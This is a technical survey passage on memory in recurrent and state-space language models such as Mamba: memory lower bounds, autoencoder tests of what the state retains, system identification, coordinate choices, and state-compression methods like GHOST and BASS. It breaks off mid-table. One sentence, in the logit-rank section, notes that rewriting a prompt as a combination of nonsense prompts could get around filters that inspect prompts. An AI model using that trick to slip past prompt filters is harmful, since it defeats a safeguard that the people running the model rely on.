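Lower bounds on memory are derived from the task instead of a trained model. *The Cost of Long Memory* (Song, 2026) considers forecasting problems in which the ideal weight on an observation j steps back is proportional to j^(−α), with α > 1. These weights eventually fall more slowly than any decaying exponential, so a linear recurrence has to approximate them with modes that decay at different rates.

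Song proved that the number of modes needed grows as the square of log(1/error). Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore takes roughly four times as many modes. The lower bound relies on the same kind of block as effective state size. A recurrence with r state numbers produces a block of rank at most r, while the singular values of the ideal block fall only exponentially in √r.

A second theorem covers nonlinear recurrences in which the difference between two states shrinks at every step to at most ρ times its previous size. ρ has to approach 1 for the forecast to be accurate. If α = 2, cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 requires a half-life about ten times longer, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

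In Song's experiments, a diagonal state-space model left 1.1 percent of the variance unexplained when the target followed a power law. When the target decayed exponentially, the model left 0.0007 percent unexplained if the decay matched its own limiting rate ρ, and 4.5 percent if the decay was slower. The model therefore fit the target poorly whenever the target's memory lasted longer than the model's, whether or not the target followed a power law. Song notes that selective models can fall outside these theorems.

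Recall tasks allow a simpler bound, in bits. A model that can store any 100 facts, each with one of 50,000 possible values, needs a different state for each of the 50,000^100 combinations, so its state must hold about 1,560 bits. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) gives a construction that reaches this kind of limit, with memory proportional to the number of facts and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves a similar bound for whole models. In a recall task with W items, a purely recurrent model that succeeds 90 percent of the time needs on the order of W log W bits of state, summed over its layers.

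These bounds are far below what real states could hold. The 8,192 numbers in a Mamba-2 head take up about 262,000 bits in single precision, enough for nearly 17,000 such facts. But the head has only 128 directions, so it can hold at most 128 keys without interference.

A state that a model updates token by token may also need more memory than the answer it provides. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (2026) gives the example of counting the ones among the last n bits. Updating the count requires knowing which bit is about to leave the window. The windows 110 and 011 both contain two ones, but if the next bit is 0, they become 100 and 110, which contain one and two. Keeping an exact count therefore requires storing all n bits, so a 1,000-bit window takes 1,000 bits of memory even though the count fits in 10.

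### What Mamba forgets

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, tested which parts of a text can be recovered from Mamba's state. They ran pretrained models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters on texts of 4 to 256 tokens and kept only the final recurrent states and the contents of the short convolutions. They then trained a second Mamba, the decoder, to reproduce the text from these states. Each text length had its own decoder, and the original model was left unchanged.

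They scored each reconstruction by how much it overlapped with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the smallest model, the score was 98.6 for 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256. Larger models generally did better. The smallest model's losses were very uneven:

| Material, in texts of 256 tokens | Result for the 130-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Web text | Score of 69.7 |
| Mathematics problems | Score of 41.6 |
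| Random number tokens | Score of 0.5 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | Score of 65.3 |
| Matching tweets in African American Vernacular English | Score of 59.7 |
| Numbers in news text | 50.8 percent missing |
| Names of organisations in news text | 35.8 percent missing |

In the largest model, 22.7 percent of numbers and 12.3 percent of organisation names were missing. When a text repeated a single token, the smallest model's decoder usually named the token correctly, but it consistently got the number of repetitions right only for texts of four tokens.

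Lack of space probably doesn't explain why the state loses tokens. A text of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains at most about 4,000 bits, while a single layer of the 370-million-parameter Mamba has 32,768 modes. Hossain and colleagues point to training data instead. In a sample of that data, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, compared with about 16,000 times for each distinct determiner, such as "the". The state also lost more tokens from texts that the model predicted less well.

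These results are harder to interpret because the decoder is itself a language model. It can guess a missing "the" from the surrounding words, but not a missing number such as 42, so part of the gap between common words and numbers may reflect guessing rather than what the state retains. The decoder cannot guess random numbers this way, but they also differ greatly from its training text, so it may fail to recover numbers that the state does retain. The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of position. According to its text, early tokens go missing up to six times as often as late ones, but according to the caption of the corresponding plot, errors are more common at later positions.

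### Rank, energy and recoverable content

Effective state size, the size of the remaining trace and the accuracy of a reconstruction measure different things. A single mode with decay 0.5 and write weight 1 shows how much they can differ. If it receives the bits 1, 1, 0, 1, its state becomes 1, 1.5, 0.75 and then 1.375, which is 1.011 in binary. These digits are the original bits in reverse order.

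The effective state size is 1 because there is only one mode. A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, so a suitable decoder can recover about the last 24 bits. But the oldest of these adds only about 10^−7 to the state, so its energy (the square of that contribution) is about 10^−14. Noise of 0.1 in the output would hide all but the latest few bits.

Energy can also be large without affecting any output. In the earlier example, writes go along (1, −1) and reads go along (1, 1), so the effective state size is zero. Counting the directions that carry most of the energy is misleading for Mamba-2 too. Its states have nearly all their energy in one direction, but a direction with little energy may still hold a fact that a later token reads.

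A state can also have high rank without holding useful content. In *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the rank of the state matrices in Qwen3-Next, a hybrid whose recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet. They counted the singular values larger than one ten-thousandth of the largest, which shows how many directions the state occupies but not whether the model reads them at later tokens. About half of the heads approached the maximum rank of 128, and the rest stayed far below it. The same heads fell into each group for prose, code and mathematics.

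The team then removed one group at a time and tested the model on finding a hidden sentence and on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model and heads removed | Hidden sentence | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, none | 93.8% | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Instruct, high-rank | 90.6% | 68.8% | 96.9% |
| Instruct, low-rank | 46.9% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Thinking, none | 90.6% | 78.1% | 96.9% |
| Thinking, high-rank | 62.5% | 65.6% | 90.6% |
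| Thinking, low-rank | 43.8% | 25.0% | 75.0% |

Sun and colleagues suggest that high-rank heads store tokens indiscriminately until the tokens interfere with one another, while low-rank heads keep a few useful patterns free of interference. The results for the Instruct model fit this explanation, but without its high-rank heads the Thinking model lost much of its ability to find the hidden sentence, so those heads are not simply redundant. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that each test had only 32 questions. If so, the drop from 93.8 to 90.6 percent is a single question.

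## System identification and the meaning of state coordinates

A layer's effective state size is the rank of a block of its input-output weights. If the coefficients are constant, those weights are enough to rebuild a complete state model. Engineers call this system identification. They construct a state and coefficients that reproduce a system's recorded inputs and outputs, without access to its internals. Anyone with a language model's parameters can inspect its states and coefficients directly, but identification theory still helps because it separates what a layer does from the coordinates used to express its state.

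### The Ho–Kalman method

If the two-mode system with decays of 0.9 and 0.5 receives a single input of 1, its outputs are 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.854. The Ho–Kalman method starts by arranging these numbers in a Hankel matrix, in which each row is the row above moved one step later:

H = [2, 1.4; 1.4, 1.06]

The two-by-two Hankel matrix has determinant 0.16, so its rank is 2 and the model needs at least two state coordinates. The fifth output, 0.7186, is consistent with two being enough. With that output as its last entry, the third row of the three-by-three Hankel matrix is 1.4 times the second minus 0.45 times the first, so the rank stays at 2.

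Every entry of H has the form C A^k B, so H is the product O R of the observability and controllability matrices. Moving every entry one step later gives H′ = [1.4, 1.06; 1.06, 0.854], which equals O A R. Any split of H into two invertible factors O and R therefore gives a model:

A = O⁻¹ H′ R⁻¹, B = first column of R, C = first row of O

The simplest split takes O as the identity matrix and R as H. The result is

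A = [0, 1; −0.45, 1.4], B = (2, 1.4), C = (1, 0)

The eigenvalues of A solve λ² − 1.4λ + 0.45 = 0. They are 0.9 and 0.5, the original decays.

Noise makes the rank harder to determine. If it changed the third output from 1.06 to 0.98, the determinant of H would be zero and the identified model would lose its second mode. Engineers therefore build larger Hankel matrices from longer records and keep only the singular values that are clearly above the noise level.

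### One behaviour, many states

The recovered model has the original decays but a different state. Splitting H with R as the identity matrix instead gives a third model. All three produce the same outputs for every input.

| What the coordinates are | A | B | C | The same state in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two modes | [0.9, 0; 0, 0.5] | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| The current output, and the next one if no input follows | [0, 1; −0.45, 1.4] | (2, 1.4) | (1, 0) | (3, 2.3) |
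| The last two inputs that would produce the state from zero, latest first | [0, −0.45; 1, 1.4] | (1, 0) | (2, 1.4) | (−0.25, 2.5) |

Any invertible matrix T turns a model into another that has identical outputs, with coefficients T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B and CT. Two models of the smallest possible size that behave the same are always related by exactly one such T, so input and output records can determine the state only up to a choice of T. The records also contain no information about unobservable or unreachable directions, so identifying the equal-decay system gives a model with only one state variable.

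The claim that coordinate 7 stores the topic therefore describes one realization, not the system's behaviour. A change of coordinates T preserves the decays. It also preserves the accuracy of the best linear probe on the whole state, because new probe weights can undo T. But it can change the accuracy of a probe on one coordinate, the angle between two states, and the share of energy in a direction. Mamba-2's states have nearly all their energy in one direction, but a suitable change of coordinates would spread that energy evenly and leave every output unchanged.

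Steering also depends on this choice, because the smallest edit that achieves a given goal can differ between coordinate systems even when the model's behaviour is the same. Suppose we want to lower the current output from 3 to 2 with the smallest possible edit to the state. In mode coordinates, that edit changes (2, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), and the next output is 1.6. In the coordinates of the second row, it changes (3, 2.3) to (2, 2.3), and the next output is 2.3.

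*Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) similarly warns that constraints on a learned state give guarantees about the model's own state, and that what those guarantees mean for the physical system depends on how the modeller constructed that state.

### How much freedom each architecture leaves

A trained layer comes with one realization, and the layer's architecture may single out the coordinates of that realization. Interpretability researchers call such a basis privileged. One way to look for a privileged basis is to find which fixed changes of coordinates preserve the form of the recurrence.

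*Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) states that a single fixed basis diagonalizes all of a layer's transitions exactly when each transition is diagonalizable and every pair commutes. Mamba and Mamba-2 meet this condition, as does Mamba-3 if complex numbers are allowed, but DeltaNet's transitions generally fail it. The form of each transition determines the remaining freedom in choosing state coordinates. The table omits one overall scale factor for the two delta-rule layers.

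| Recurrence | Coordinate changes that keep its form |
|---|---|
| Constant, unrestricted A | Any invertible mixing |
| Mamba, distinct decays | Rescaling and reordering modes |
| Mamba-2, one decay per head | Any invertible mixing |
| Mamba-3, pairs with different angles | Turning, mirroring and rescaling each pair; reordering pairs |
| Gated DeltaNet | Rotating or mirroring the whole key space |
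| Kimi Delta Attention | Reordering coordinates and flipping their signs |

If all the decays in a Mamba channel differ, the mode axes are the only directions that keep a diagonal transition diagonal. "The mode with decay 0.9" therefore has a definite meaning, apart from scale. Multiplying that mode's write weight by 10 and dividing its read weight by 10 changes the state (1, 1) to (10, 1) but doesn't change the outputs, so the size of a mode's value means little without its read weight. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) uses this freedom to remove redundant parameters from its own family of layers. If every write weight is nonzero, a change of basis sets them all to 1 and moves their scale into the read maps.

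In the original Mamba, a researcher can build such a rescaling into the weights only if it is the same in every channel, because all channels of a layer share one write map and one read map.

Each Mamba-2 head multiplies its state by a single decay factor at each step, and the result is the same whether the state's coordinates are mixed before or after that multiplication. As Shang and colleagues note, the recurrence therefore allows any invertible mixing of its 128 directions, as long as the write and read maps change to match. Nothing in the recurrence distinguishes coordinate 7 from a blend of coordinates 7 and 8.

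The rest of the layer does distinguish between choices of state coordinates. Mamba-2 applies SiLU to each entry of the write and read maps separately, so mixing entries before the activation gives a different result from mixing them after. For example, entries of 1 and −1 become 0.73 and −0.27, which add up to 0.46, but adding them first gives 0, and SiLU of 0 is 0. Reordering the entries is the only change of basis that gives the same result before or after SiLU. New projection weights can't reproduce a change of basis that mixes entries, so Shang and colleagues apply theirs as an extra multiplication while the model runs.

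The trained basis is therefore privileged in how the network computes the maps, but not in how the state evolves. That gives some reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful, but it isn't evidence that they are. Shang and colleagues found that the directions most important to the outputs do not align with the trained coordinates.

**Delta-rule layers.** Gated DeltaNet uses the same key to erase and to write. Rotating the state coordinates preserves that match, but stretching some directions more than others would break it. The separate decays in Kimi Delta Attention rule out rotations too, so its recurrence singles out a basis even without an activation function.

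### Coordinates that change with the text

There is much more freedom in choosing the coordinates if they may change from token to token. After an input of 1, the two-mode state takes the values (1, 1), (0.9, 0.5) and (0.81, 0.25). If the unit for each mode shrinks at the same rate as the mode, the state stays at (1, 1) and the read map takes those three values instead. The outputs are still 2, 1.4 and 1.06.

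Rochau proves that this works for any recurrence with invertible transitions, including those that no fixed basis diagonalizes. The state becomes a running sum that never decays, and the write and read maps account for the forgetting instead. Those maps may depend on the entire text so far. They also become numerically unusable, because the write to the fast mode doubles in scale at every token and exceeds the largest single-precision number after about 128 tokens.

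Even the claim that "this trace fades from the state" thus assumes coordinates that stay fixed. This matters in practice for Mamba-3, whose rotations can move into the write and read maps in the same way. After this change, the direction of the state in the parity example no longer gives the answer. The layer instead has to carry the parity in an accumulated angle alongside the state. A probe on the state alone would find no parity, although the two versions have identical outputs.

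### Identifying systems whose coefficients vary

The Ho–Kalman method assumes constant coefficients. Petreczky, Tóth and Mercère (2016), in *Realization Theory for LPV State-Space Representations with Affine Dependence*, extended it to parameter-varying systems of the form

A(p_t) = A_0 + p_t1 A_1 + p_t2 A_2 + …

with matching formulas for the write and read maps. Engineers call p_t the scheduling signal. If the system's behaviour has an impulse-response description, a model of this form exists exactly when a suitably enlarged Hankel matrix has finite rank, and that rank is the size of the smallest model. The team proved that a version of the Ho–Kalman algorithm constructs it. Any two smallest models differ by one constant T, whatever the scheduling signal does.

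The theorem assumes that the input and the scheduling signal can vary independently, but in a selective model they cannot. Different parameter-varying systems can therefore produce the same outputs on every text. For example, a layer that writes p_t x_t and one that writes p_t² are different systems if p_t and x_t can vary separately, but if p_t always equals x_t, no experiment can distinguish them. The uniqueness of T then holds for the enlarged system, in which the two signals vary independently, but not for the behaviour that texts can produce.

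A later version, from *Minimal realizations of input-output behaviors by LPV state-space representations with affine dependency* (Petreczky, Tóth and Mercère, 2023), covers every starting state at once. It shows that a model is as small as possible exactly when it is observable, provided that the possible parameter values form a convex set with a nonempty interior and, in discrete time, that every transition is invertible.

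Mamba's transitions are invertible, but its decays do not form a convex set. For example, two modes with A = −1 and −2 have decays d and d², which can be (0.9, 0.81) or (0.5, 0.25) but not their average, (0.7, 0.53). Using the timestep as the parameter makes the set convex, but the decays then depend on the parameter exponentially instead of linearly. Gated DeltaNet can also fail the invertibility condition, because a token can completely erase a direction of the state.

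**A closer fit.** State-affine systems have no separate scheduling signal:

h_t = A(x_t) h_(t-1) + b(x_t), y_t = C h_t + d

In a state-affine model, A and b can be any functions of the current input, including exponentials. A selective layer differs only in that its read map C_t also varies with the input. Treating the output as one more state coordinate removes this difference, because C_t A_t h_(t-1) + C_t B_t x_t is itself a state-affine update. *Stability of input-output maps and their minimal realizations* (Petreczky, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result that all the smallest state-affine models of a behaviour are related by a fixed change of coordinates, which may include a constant shift.

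They also show that if the influence of early inputs on the output fades to zero at a rate that holds for all input sequences, it must fade exponentially. The state of every smallest model then fades at the same rate, so the rate is a property of the input-output behaviour, unlike the state coordinates.

These results assume that any input can follow any other. In the original Mamba, an experimenter can arrange this by supplying vectors after the short convolution, but not by choosing tokens alone, because the convolution reads four tokens at a time and consecutive windows share three of them.

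Engineers often have long noisy records instead of a clean impulse response. Subspace methods use these records to estimate the map from past inputs and outputs to future outputs. They then factor the map to obtain a sequence of states, and fit the coefficients to that sequence by least squares. Cox and Tóth (2020), in *Linear Parameter-Varying Subspace Identification*, built a common framework for subspace identification when the coefficients are combinations of chosen functions of the scheduling signal.

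Cox and Tóth's basic version assumes that the input and the scheduling signal are quasi-stationary (roughly, their long-run averages settle down) and that neither is correlated with the noise. Text that a model only reads can meet the noise condition, but generated text is different because each sampled token is both an output and the next input. Cox and Tóth describe a similar case, an inverted pendulum whose measured angle is also its scheduling signal, and handle it with a closed-loop version that requires independence only from future noise.

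Stationarity is harder to guarantee, since documents change subject and style.

The number of terms is another obstacle. If a transition is a sum of 17 terms, a product of ten transitions has 17^10 terms, or about two trillion. Cox and Tóth reduce this burden but do not remove it. Earlier methods often assumed that the scheduling signal was periodic or random from step to step, and text satisfies neither assumption.

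Sontag and colleagues proved that constant inputs cannot identify a typical bilinear system, and neither can any single pulse, meaning an input held at one level for a while and then switched off. Pulses of one fixed height and every possible duration are together enough.

A small discrete-time example shows why duration matters. In one version of the two-mode system, each input of 1 also adds a fifth of the fast mode's value to the slow mode. In a second version, it instead adds a fifth of the slow mode's value to the fast mode. Both versions start at zero.

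| Inputs | Outputs of the first system | Outputs of the second system |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3.6, 4.94 | 2, 3.6, 4.94 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1.4, 1.06 | 2, 1.4, 1.06 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2, 3.6, 2.64 | 2, 3.6, 2.56 |

No constant input separates these systems, but a pulse that lasts two steps does.

Like a bilinear system, a selective layer has no separate scheduling signal, but the theorem does not cover the layer's nonlinear gates. The theorem also assumes continuous time and noise-free records. This particular ambiguity cannot arise in Mamba, because its modes never mix, but a related one can. A text that repeats a single token shows only how that token's write map combines with its own read map. Learning how one token's write map combines with another token's read map requires texts that contain both tokens.

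### What identification adds when the weights are known

Identification theory can make a model smaller without changing its behaviour. The 2023 procedure from Petreczky and colleagues finds the state directions that never affect any output, chooses a basis that lists them last, and deletes them. Trained layers rarely have directions with exactly no effect, so useful compression must also remove those with weak effects, which introduces some error. Chahine and colleagues studied this kind of compression in Mamba and found that its structure, in which every channel has its own small recurrence, limits the gains.

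Control theory also offers a test of whether two models share a state. *Algebraic characterization of equivalence between oracle-based iterative algorithms* (2025) compares algorithms through their transfer functions, which describe the input-output behaviour of systems with constant coefficients. If two systems have the same input-output behaviour and both use the smallest state that can produce it, Sontag and colleagues give a formula for the matrix that converts one state into the other. For constant coefficients, this matrix is the first system's controllability matrix times the inverse of the second's. In the two-mode example, it converts (3, 2.3) back into (2, 1).

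Two separately trained language models will never match exactly, but a researcher could fit a linear map T between their states by regression, using states recorded from the same texts. A good fit would show that one model's state linearly determines the other's, but the models' outputs could still depend on different parts of that state.

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that applies Ho–Kalman or subspace identification to a trained recurrent language model. Some work instead uses a state-space network to model another system. *Controller Design for Structured State-space Models via Contraction Theory* (2026) fits such a network to the other system's input and output records, then designs a controller for the fitted network.

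The closest work on language models treats the whole network as the system. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) builds a matrix much like a Hankel matrix. Each row is a possible beginning of a text, and each column is a continuation plus a candidate next token. Each entry is the candidate token's log-probability minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary. The paper proves that if this matrix has rank d, a state of d numbers, multiplied at each step by a matrix specific to the current token, can reproduce all the model's predictions.

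Real models satisfy this only approximately. For OLMo-7b, a transformer, the singular values fall off as a power law with an exponent of about 0.54, so the thousandth is still around 2.5 percent of the first. They don't drop sharply like those of the two-mode system, which has a rank of 2. The structure is still strong enough to exploit. The team expressed a prompt's row as a combination of rows for nonsense prompts, then generated a coherent continuation by querying OLMo-1b on the nonsense prompts alone. They note that this could get around filters that inspect prompts.

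*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) turns the idea into an identification algorithm that queries a model for its next-token log-probabilities and provably learns a close copy in polynomial time, provided the approximation error falls fast enough as the rank d grows. For OLMo2-1b, the error fell only as about d^(−0.1), far slower than the theorem requires. At that rate, halving the error takes roughly a thousand times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on the small model TinyStories-8M with a rank of 4,000, produced readable but odd stories, such as one about a bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

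A state identified in this way summarises everything that affects the network's predictions, but it is determined only up to a change of coordinates. We cannot tell from it which layer holds a given fact, or whether a recurrent state holds that fact.

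## State directions that are both written and read

Trained layers rarely have state directions with no effect, so shrinking a state requires ranking directions by how much they matter. Neither Gramian is enough for this on its own. Suppose one mode has a write weight of 10 and a read weight of 0.01, while another has a similar decay and weights of 1 and 1. An input of 1 adds 10 to the first mode and 1 to the second, so the first ranks far higher under the controllability Gramian, even though it adds only 0.1 to the output and the second adds 1. If the first mode's two weights are swapped, it still adds only 0.1 to the output but ranks far higher under the observability Gramian.

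In the extreme cases, a state direction is written by the inputs but never read by the outputs, or read but never written. Deleting either kind of direction leaves the outputs unchanged if the state starts at zero.

### Hankel singular values

Let P be the controllability Gramian and Q the observability Gramian. A change of coordinates T alters both, to T⁻¹PT⁻ᵀ and TᵀQT, so the size of an entry in either one depends on the choice of coordinates. Their product becomes T⁻¹PQT, which has the same eigenvalues as PQ. The square roots of those eigenvalues are the Hankel singular values:

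σ_i = √λ_i(PQ)

Hankel singular values rank state directions by how strongly inputs drive them and how strongly they affect outputs. These values are the same for every realization of the smallest possible size, and they are the singular values of the infinite version of the Hankel matrix from the Ho–Kalman method.

For a diagonal recurrence with decays a_1, a_2 and so on, Chahine and colleagues give both Gramians in closed form:

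P_ij = (BBᵀ)_ij / (1 − a_i a_j), Q_ij = (CᵀC)_ij / (1 − a_i a_j)

In the two-mode system with decays of 0.9 and 0.5, B and C have the same entries, so both Gramians equal [5.26, 1.82; 1.82, 1.33]. The Hankel singular values are therefore the eigenvalues of that matrix, 5.98 and 0.62.

### Balanced truncation and its error bound

Any stable system that is controllable and observable has coordinates in which P and Q are the same diagonal matrix, with the Hankel singular values on the diagonal. Engineers call this a balanced realization. Balanced truncation deletes the coordinates with the smallest values and keeps the rest of the coefficients as they are. When the coefficients are constant, the error has a guaranteed limit:

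peak gain of the error ≤ 2 × (sum of the deleted Hankel singular values)

The peak gain is the largest ratio of output size to input size over all inputs, where size is the square root of energy.

In the two-mode system, the two Gramians are already equal, so balancing requires only a rotation. The strong direction is (0.93, 0.36) and the weak one is (−0.36, 0.93). Keeping only the strong direction gives a one-mode system with a decay of 0.847. The table compares this system with the original and with a cruder reduction that deletes the fast mode.

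| Weight on an input | Original | Strong direction only | Slow mode only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 2 | 1.68 | 1 |
| One step back | 1.4 | 1.42 | 0.9 |
| Two steps back | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.81 |
| Three steps back | 0.854 | 1.02 | 0.729 |
| Sum over all steps | 12 | 10.96 | 10 |

A steady input of 1 eventually produces an output equal to the sum in the last row, and for the original system that sum, 12, is also the peak gain. The error bound for balanced truncation is 1.24, and the largest actual error is 1.04, which occurs for steady inputs. Deleting the fast mode produces an error of 2, which exceeds the bound. Much of the work on trained models deletes original coordinates from a layer, but as Bhattacharya points out, the bound covers the balanced system and does not apply to such deletions.

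### Averaging a gated layer into a constant one

Chahine and colleagues first developed a method that shrinks layers with constant coefficients during training. At intervals, it computes each layer's Hankel singular values and keeps the fewest directions whose values add up to a chosen share of the total. Removing the other directions makes sense only if weak directions stay weak later in training. A theorem by Hermann Weyl limits how far each value can move in one update, but they observed only in their training runs that the directions' ranking stays stable.

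On CIFAR-10, a set of small images to classify, the method cut the average state from 384 numbers to 93 and reached 85.7 percent accuracy, compared with 86.5 percent for the full network. A network that had the smaller state from the start reached only 81.8 percent. On tasks where state size made little difference to accuracy, the method did not improve it.

Input-dependent gating makes the Gramians depend on the text. One way around this is to find a single P and Q that satisfy the Gramian conditions for every input. For a Mamba-2 head with decay a_t, the observability condition would be (1 − a_t²) Q ≥ C_tᵀC_t at every token. A decay of 0.999 forces Q to be at least 500 times C_tᵀC_t, so tokens that barely change the state would dominate the result. Chahine and colleagues consider this too restrictive and average the dynamics instead.

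For each Mamba channel, one method averages the timestep, write map and read map over many inputs, then balances the resulting constant system. It stores the change of coordinates and applies it to the write and read maps the layer computes at each token. The gates therefore keep varying while the model runs, and only the choice of directions depends on the averages. The error bound holds for the averaged system, not the gated layer.

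An average can also hide a direction completely, as it did with the read maps (1, 1) and (1, −1). The hidden coordinate would then get a Hankel singular value of zero. Chahine and colleagues warn that the averaged system may be neither controllable nor observable.

The method was tested on Mamba by classifying film reviews. The average state shrank from 128 numbers to about 12, training ran about four times faster than at full size, and accuracy stayed competitive. But accuracy hardly depended on state size in this task, and deleting directions at random worked about as well, though with more variation between runs. The test therefore gives little evidence that the averaged Hankel singular values identify the right directions.

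### Scoring one coordinate at a time

GHOST, the method of Menezes and Kyrillidis, works from recorded runs of Mamba-2. It gives each state coordinate i the score

s_i = √(average of h_i² c_i²)

where h_i is the coordinate's value, c_i is its read weight at the same token, and the average covers tokens, texts and all the heads that share the read map. The factor h_i² stands in for controllability and c_i² for observability. The product also has a direct meaning. Deleting coordinate i removes h_i c_i from the current output, so the squared score is the average squared error that the deletion causes there. GHOST deletes the lowest-scoring coordinates in one layer, runs the texts through the pruned layer, and then scores the next layer on the altered signals.

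Squaring before averaging avoids the problem with (1, 1) and (1, −1), because each coordinate has a squared read weight of 1 at both tokens. GHOST still has no error bound, and it does not account for a coordinate's effect on later outputs.

It also scores coordinates separately because they evolve independently in a Mamba-2 head, but their contributions add up in the output. If two coordinates contribute 3 and −3, deleting either one alone causes a squared error of 9, but deleting both causes none. If both contribute 3, deleting both causes a squared error of 36, although their separate errors sum to 18. Menezes and Kyrillidis say that minimising the scores is equivalent to minimising the error, which is true for one coordinate but not for a set.

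The table gives their perplexities on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing half of the state.

| Parameters | Full state | GHOST | Random half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 25.85 | 29.06 | 45.60 |
| 370 million | 18.13 | 19.96 | 23.71 |
| 780 million | 14.97 | 16.13 | 5,197 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.17 | 14.23 | 17.77 |
| 2.7 billion | 11.46 | 12.14 | 15.93 |

Choosing which coordinates to delete by the size of their trained weights gave a perplexity of 29.34 on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, worse than choosing at random. Some coordinates with small weights were very active on real text, and some with large weights were nearly idle. A researcher therefore can't tell from the weights alone which coordinates a model uses.

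Menezes and Kyrillidis also tried each factor of the score separately on that model. With half the state removed, perplexity was 14.56 using state energy alone, 16.16 using the squared read weight alone, and 14.23 using their product. With 90 percent removed, the perplexities were 2,158, 33.12 and 25.07, respectively. State energy alone therefore works fairly well when half the state is removed but fails badly at 90 percent.

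Bhattacharya reran the released code on the 130- and 780-million-parameter models and compared its ranking of modes with a simpler one, based on the average energy of each mode's contribution to the output. Bhattacharya used different evaluation texts, so the perplexities differ from those above.

| Half of the state removed by | 130 million | 780 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 12.30 | 8.07 |
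| Plain energy ranking | 13.58 | 8.53 |
| GHOST, its own sample texts | 13.98 | 8.77 |
| GHOST, Bhattacharya's sample texts | 13.86 | 8.71 |

The rerun also reproduced the published losses on WikiText-2, so a broken installation does not explain the gap. The two rankings measure nearly the same quantity, and the difference may come from how each is applied. Bhattacharya defines a separate set of modes to keep for each channel, while GHOST has to delete a coordinate from every head that shares its maps.

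Bhattacharya also found a flaw in the code, which records states from the slow reference version of the layer. If the faster version is installed, the model uses that instead, and the code deletes nothing and gives no warning. A user could then mistake an unchanged model for a perfectly compressed one.

### Full Gramians and a rotation

A method that scores coordinates can only keep or delete the axes it is given. In the two-mode system, the best single direction was (0.93, 0.36), which no choice of axis can match. BASS, which Shang and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for such mixed directions in Mamba-2:

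1. Run the model on four texts of 1,024 tokens and record the write and read maps, B_t and C_t, in every layer.
2. Average B_t B_tᵀ to get an empirical controllability Gramian W_c, and average the same product for the read maps to get an empirical observability Gramian W_o.
3. Factor them as W_c = L_c L_cᵀ and W_o = L_o L_oᵀ, then take the singular value decomposition L_oᵀ L_c = U Σ Vᵀ. The diagonal of Σ holds the empirical Hankel singular values.
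4. Keep the directions spanned by the first r columns of L_c V, put perpendicular axes Q through them, and replace the maps at every token by QᵀB_t and QᵀC_t.

The rotation introduces no error because a Mamba-2 head multiplies its whole state by one decay, so all the error comes from dropping directions. With all 128 directions kept, the transformed model had exactly the same perplexity as the original.

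The choice of directions is less exact. If the decay were constant, every term of the true Gramian would be weighted the same way, and a plain average would give the same ranking. In a gated layer, one write may last for hundreds of tokens and another for two, yet W_c weights them equally. W_c also leaves out the size of the signal x_t that each token writes. Step 4 departs from the classical method as well. Balanced truncation generally needs slanted axes that depend on both Gramians, while BASS drops whatever is perpendicular to the directions it keeps. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the classical guarantee does not apply and judge the method by its results.

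Averaging reads and writes separately also discards their timing. A mode can have high averages for both yet contribute nothing if the model reads it only at tokens where it is empty. Bhattacharya tried a score of this kind on the original Mamba, multiplying each mode's average write energy by its average read energy. It did worse than the plain energy ranking at every model size tested. For the 130-million-parameter model, keeping half the modes gave a perplexity of 14.52 with this Hankel-style score and 14.16 with the plain ranking.

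### Dividing the state among layers

GHOST removes the same share of every layer. Shang and colleagues add a second method, SPAR, that fixes the total number of directions to keep and divides it among the layers. SPAR chooses directions one at a time, each time taking the next direction from whichever layer has the largest remaining squared Hankel singular value. For example, suppose the squared values are 9, 1 and 0.1 in one layer and 5, 4 and 3 in another, and four directions can be kept. An equal split drops the directions with values 0.1 and 3. SPAR keeps one direction in the first layer and three in the second, so it drops those with values 1 and 0.1. SPAR treats a unit of Hankel energy as equally valuable in every layer, which no theorem guarantees.

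The experiments used five Mamba-2 models with 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Each model completed 96 recall trials, in which it had to repeat a five-digit number hidden in 512 tokens of text. The table gives averages over the five models, relative to the uncompressed models.

| Method | Perplexity rise, half kept | Recall retained, half kept | Perplexity rise, quarter kept | Recall retained, quarter kept |
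|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | 9.3% | 67% | 643% | 1% |
| BASS, equal split | 4.2% | 69% | 16.8% | 5% |
| BASS with SPAR | 1.9% | 97% | 6.9% | 77% |

The 643 percent comes largely from one model, with 370 million parameters, whose perplexity rose from 18 to 460. For the largest model, GHOST raised perplexity by 33 percent. Shang and colleagues also tested their own version of a per-coordinate score like GHOST's, which raised perplexity by 8.6 percent at half the state and 116 percent at a quarter. This is a fairer comparison for the rotation, which still performs clearly better.

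However, the rotation improved recall only slightly. At half the state, BASS with an equal split retained 69 percent of recall, and GHOST retained 67 percent. Nearly all the improvement came from dividing the state unevenly.

The team also chose directions using one Gramian at a time. At a quarter of the state, these were the rises in perplexity:

| Parameters | Both Gramians | Writes only | Reads only |
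|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 25.4% | 28.6% | 34.7% |
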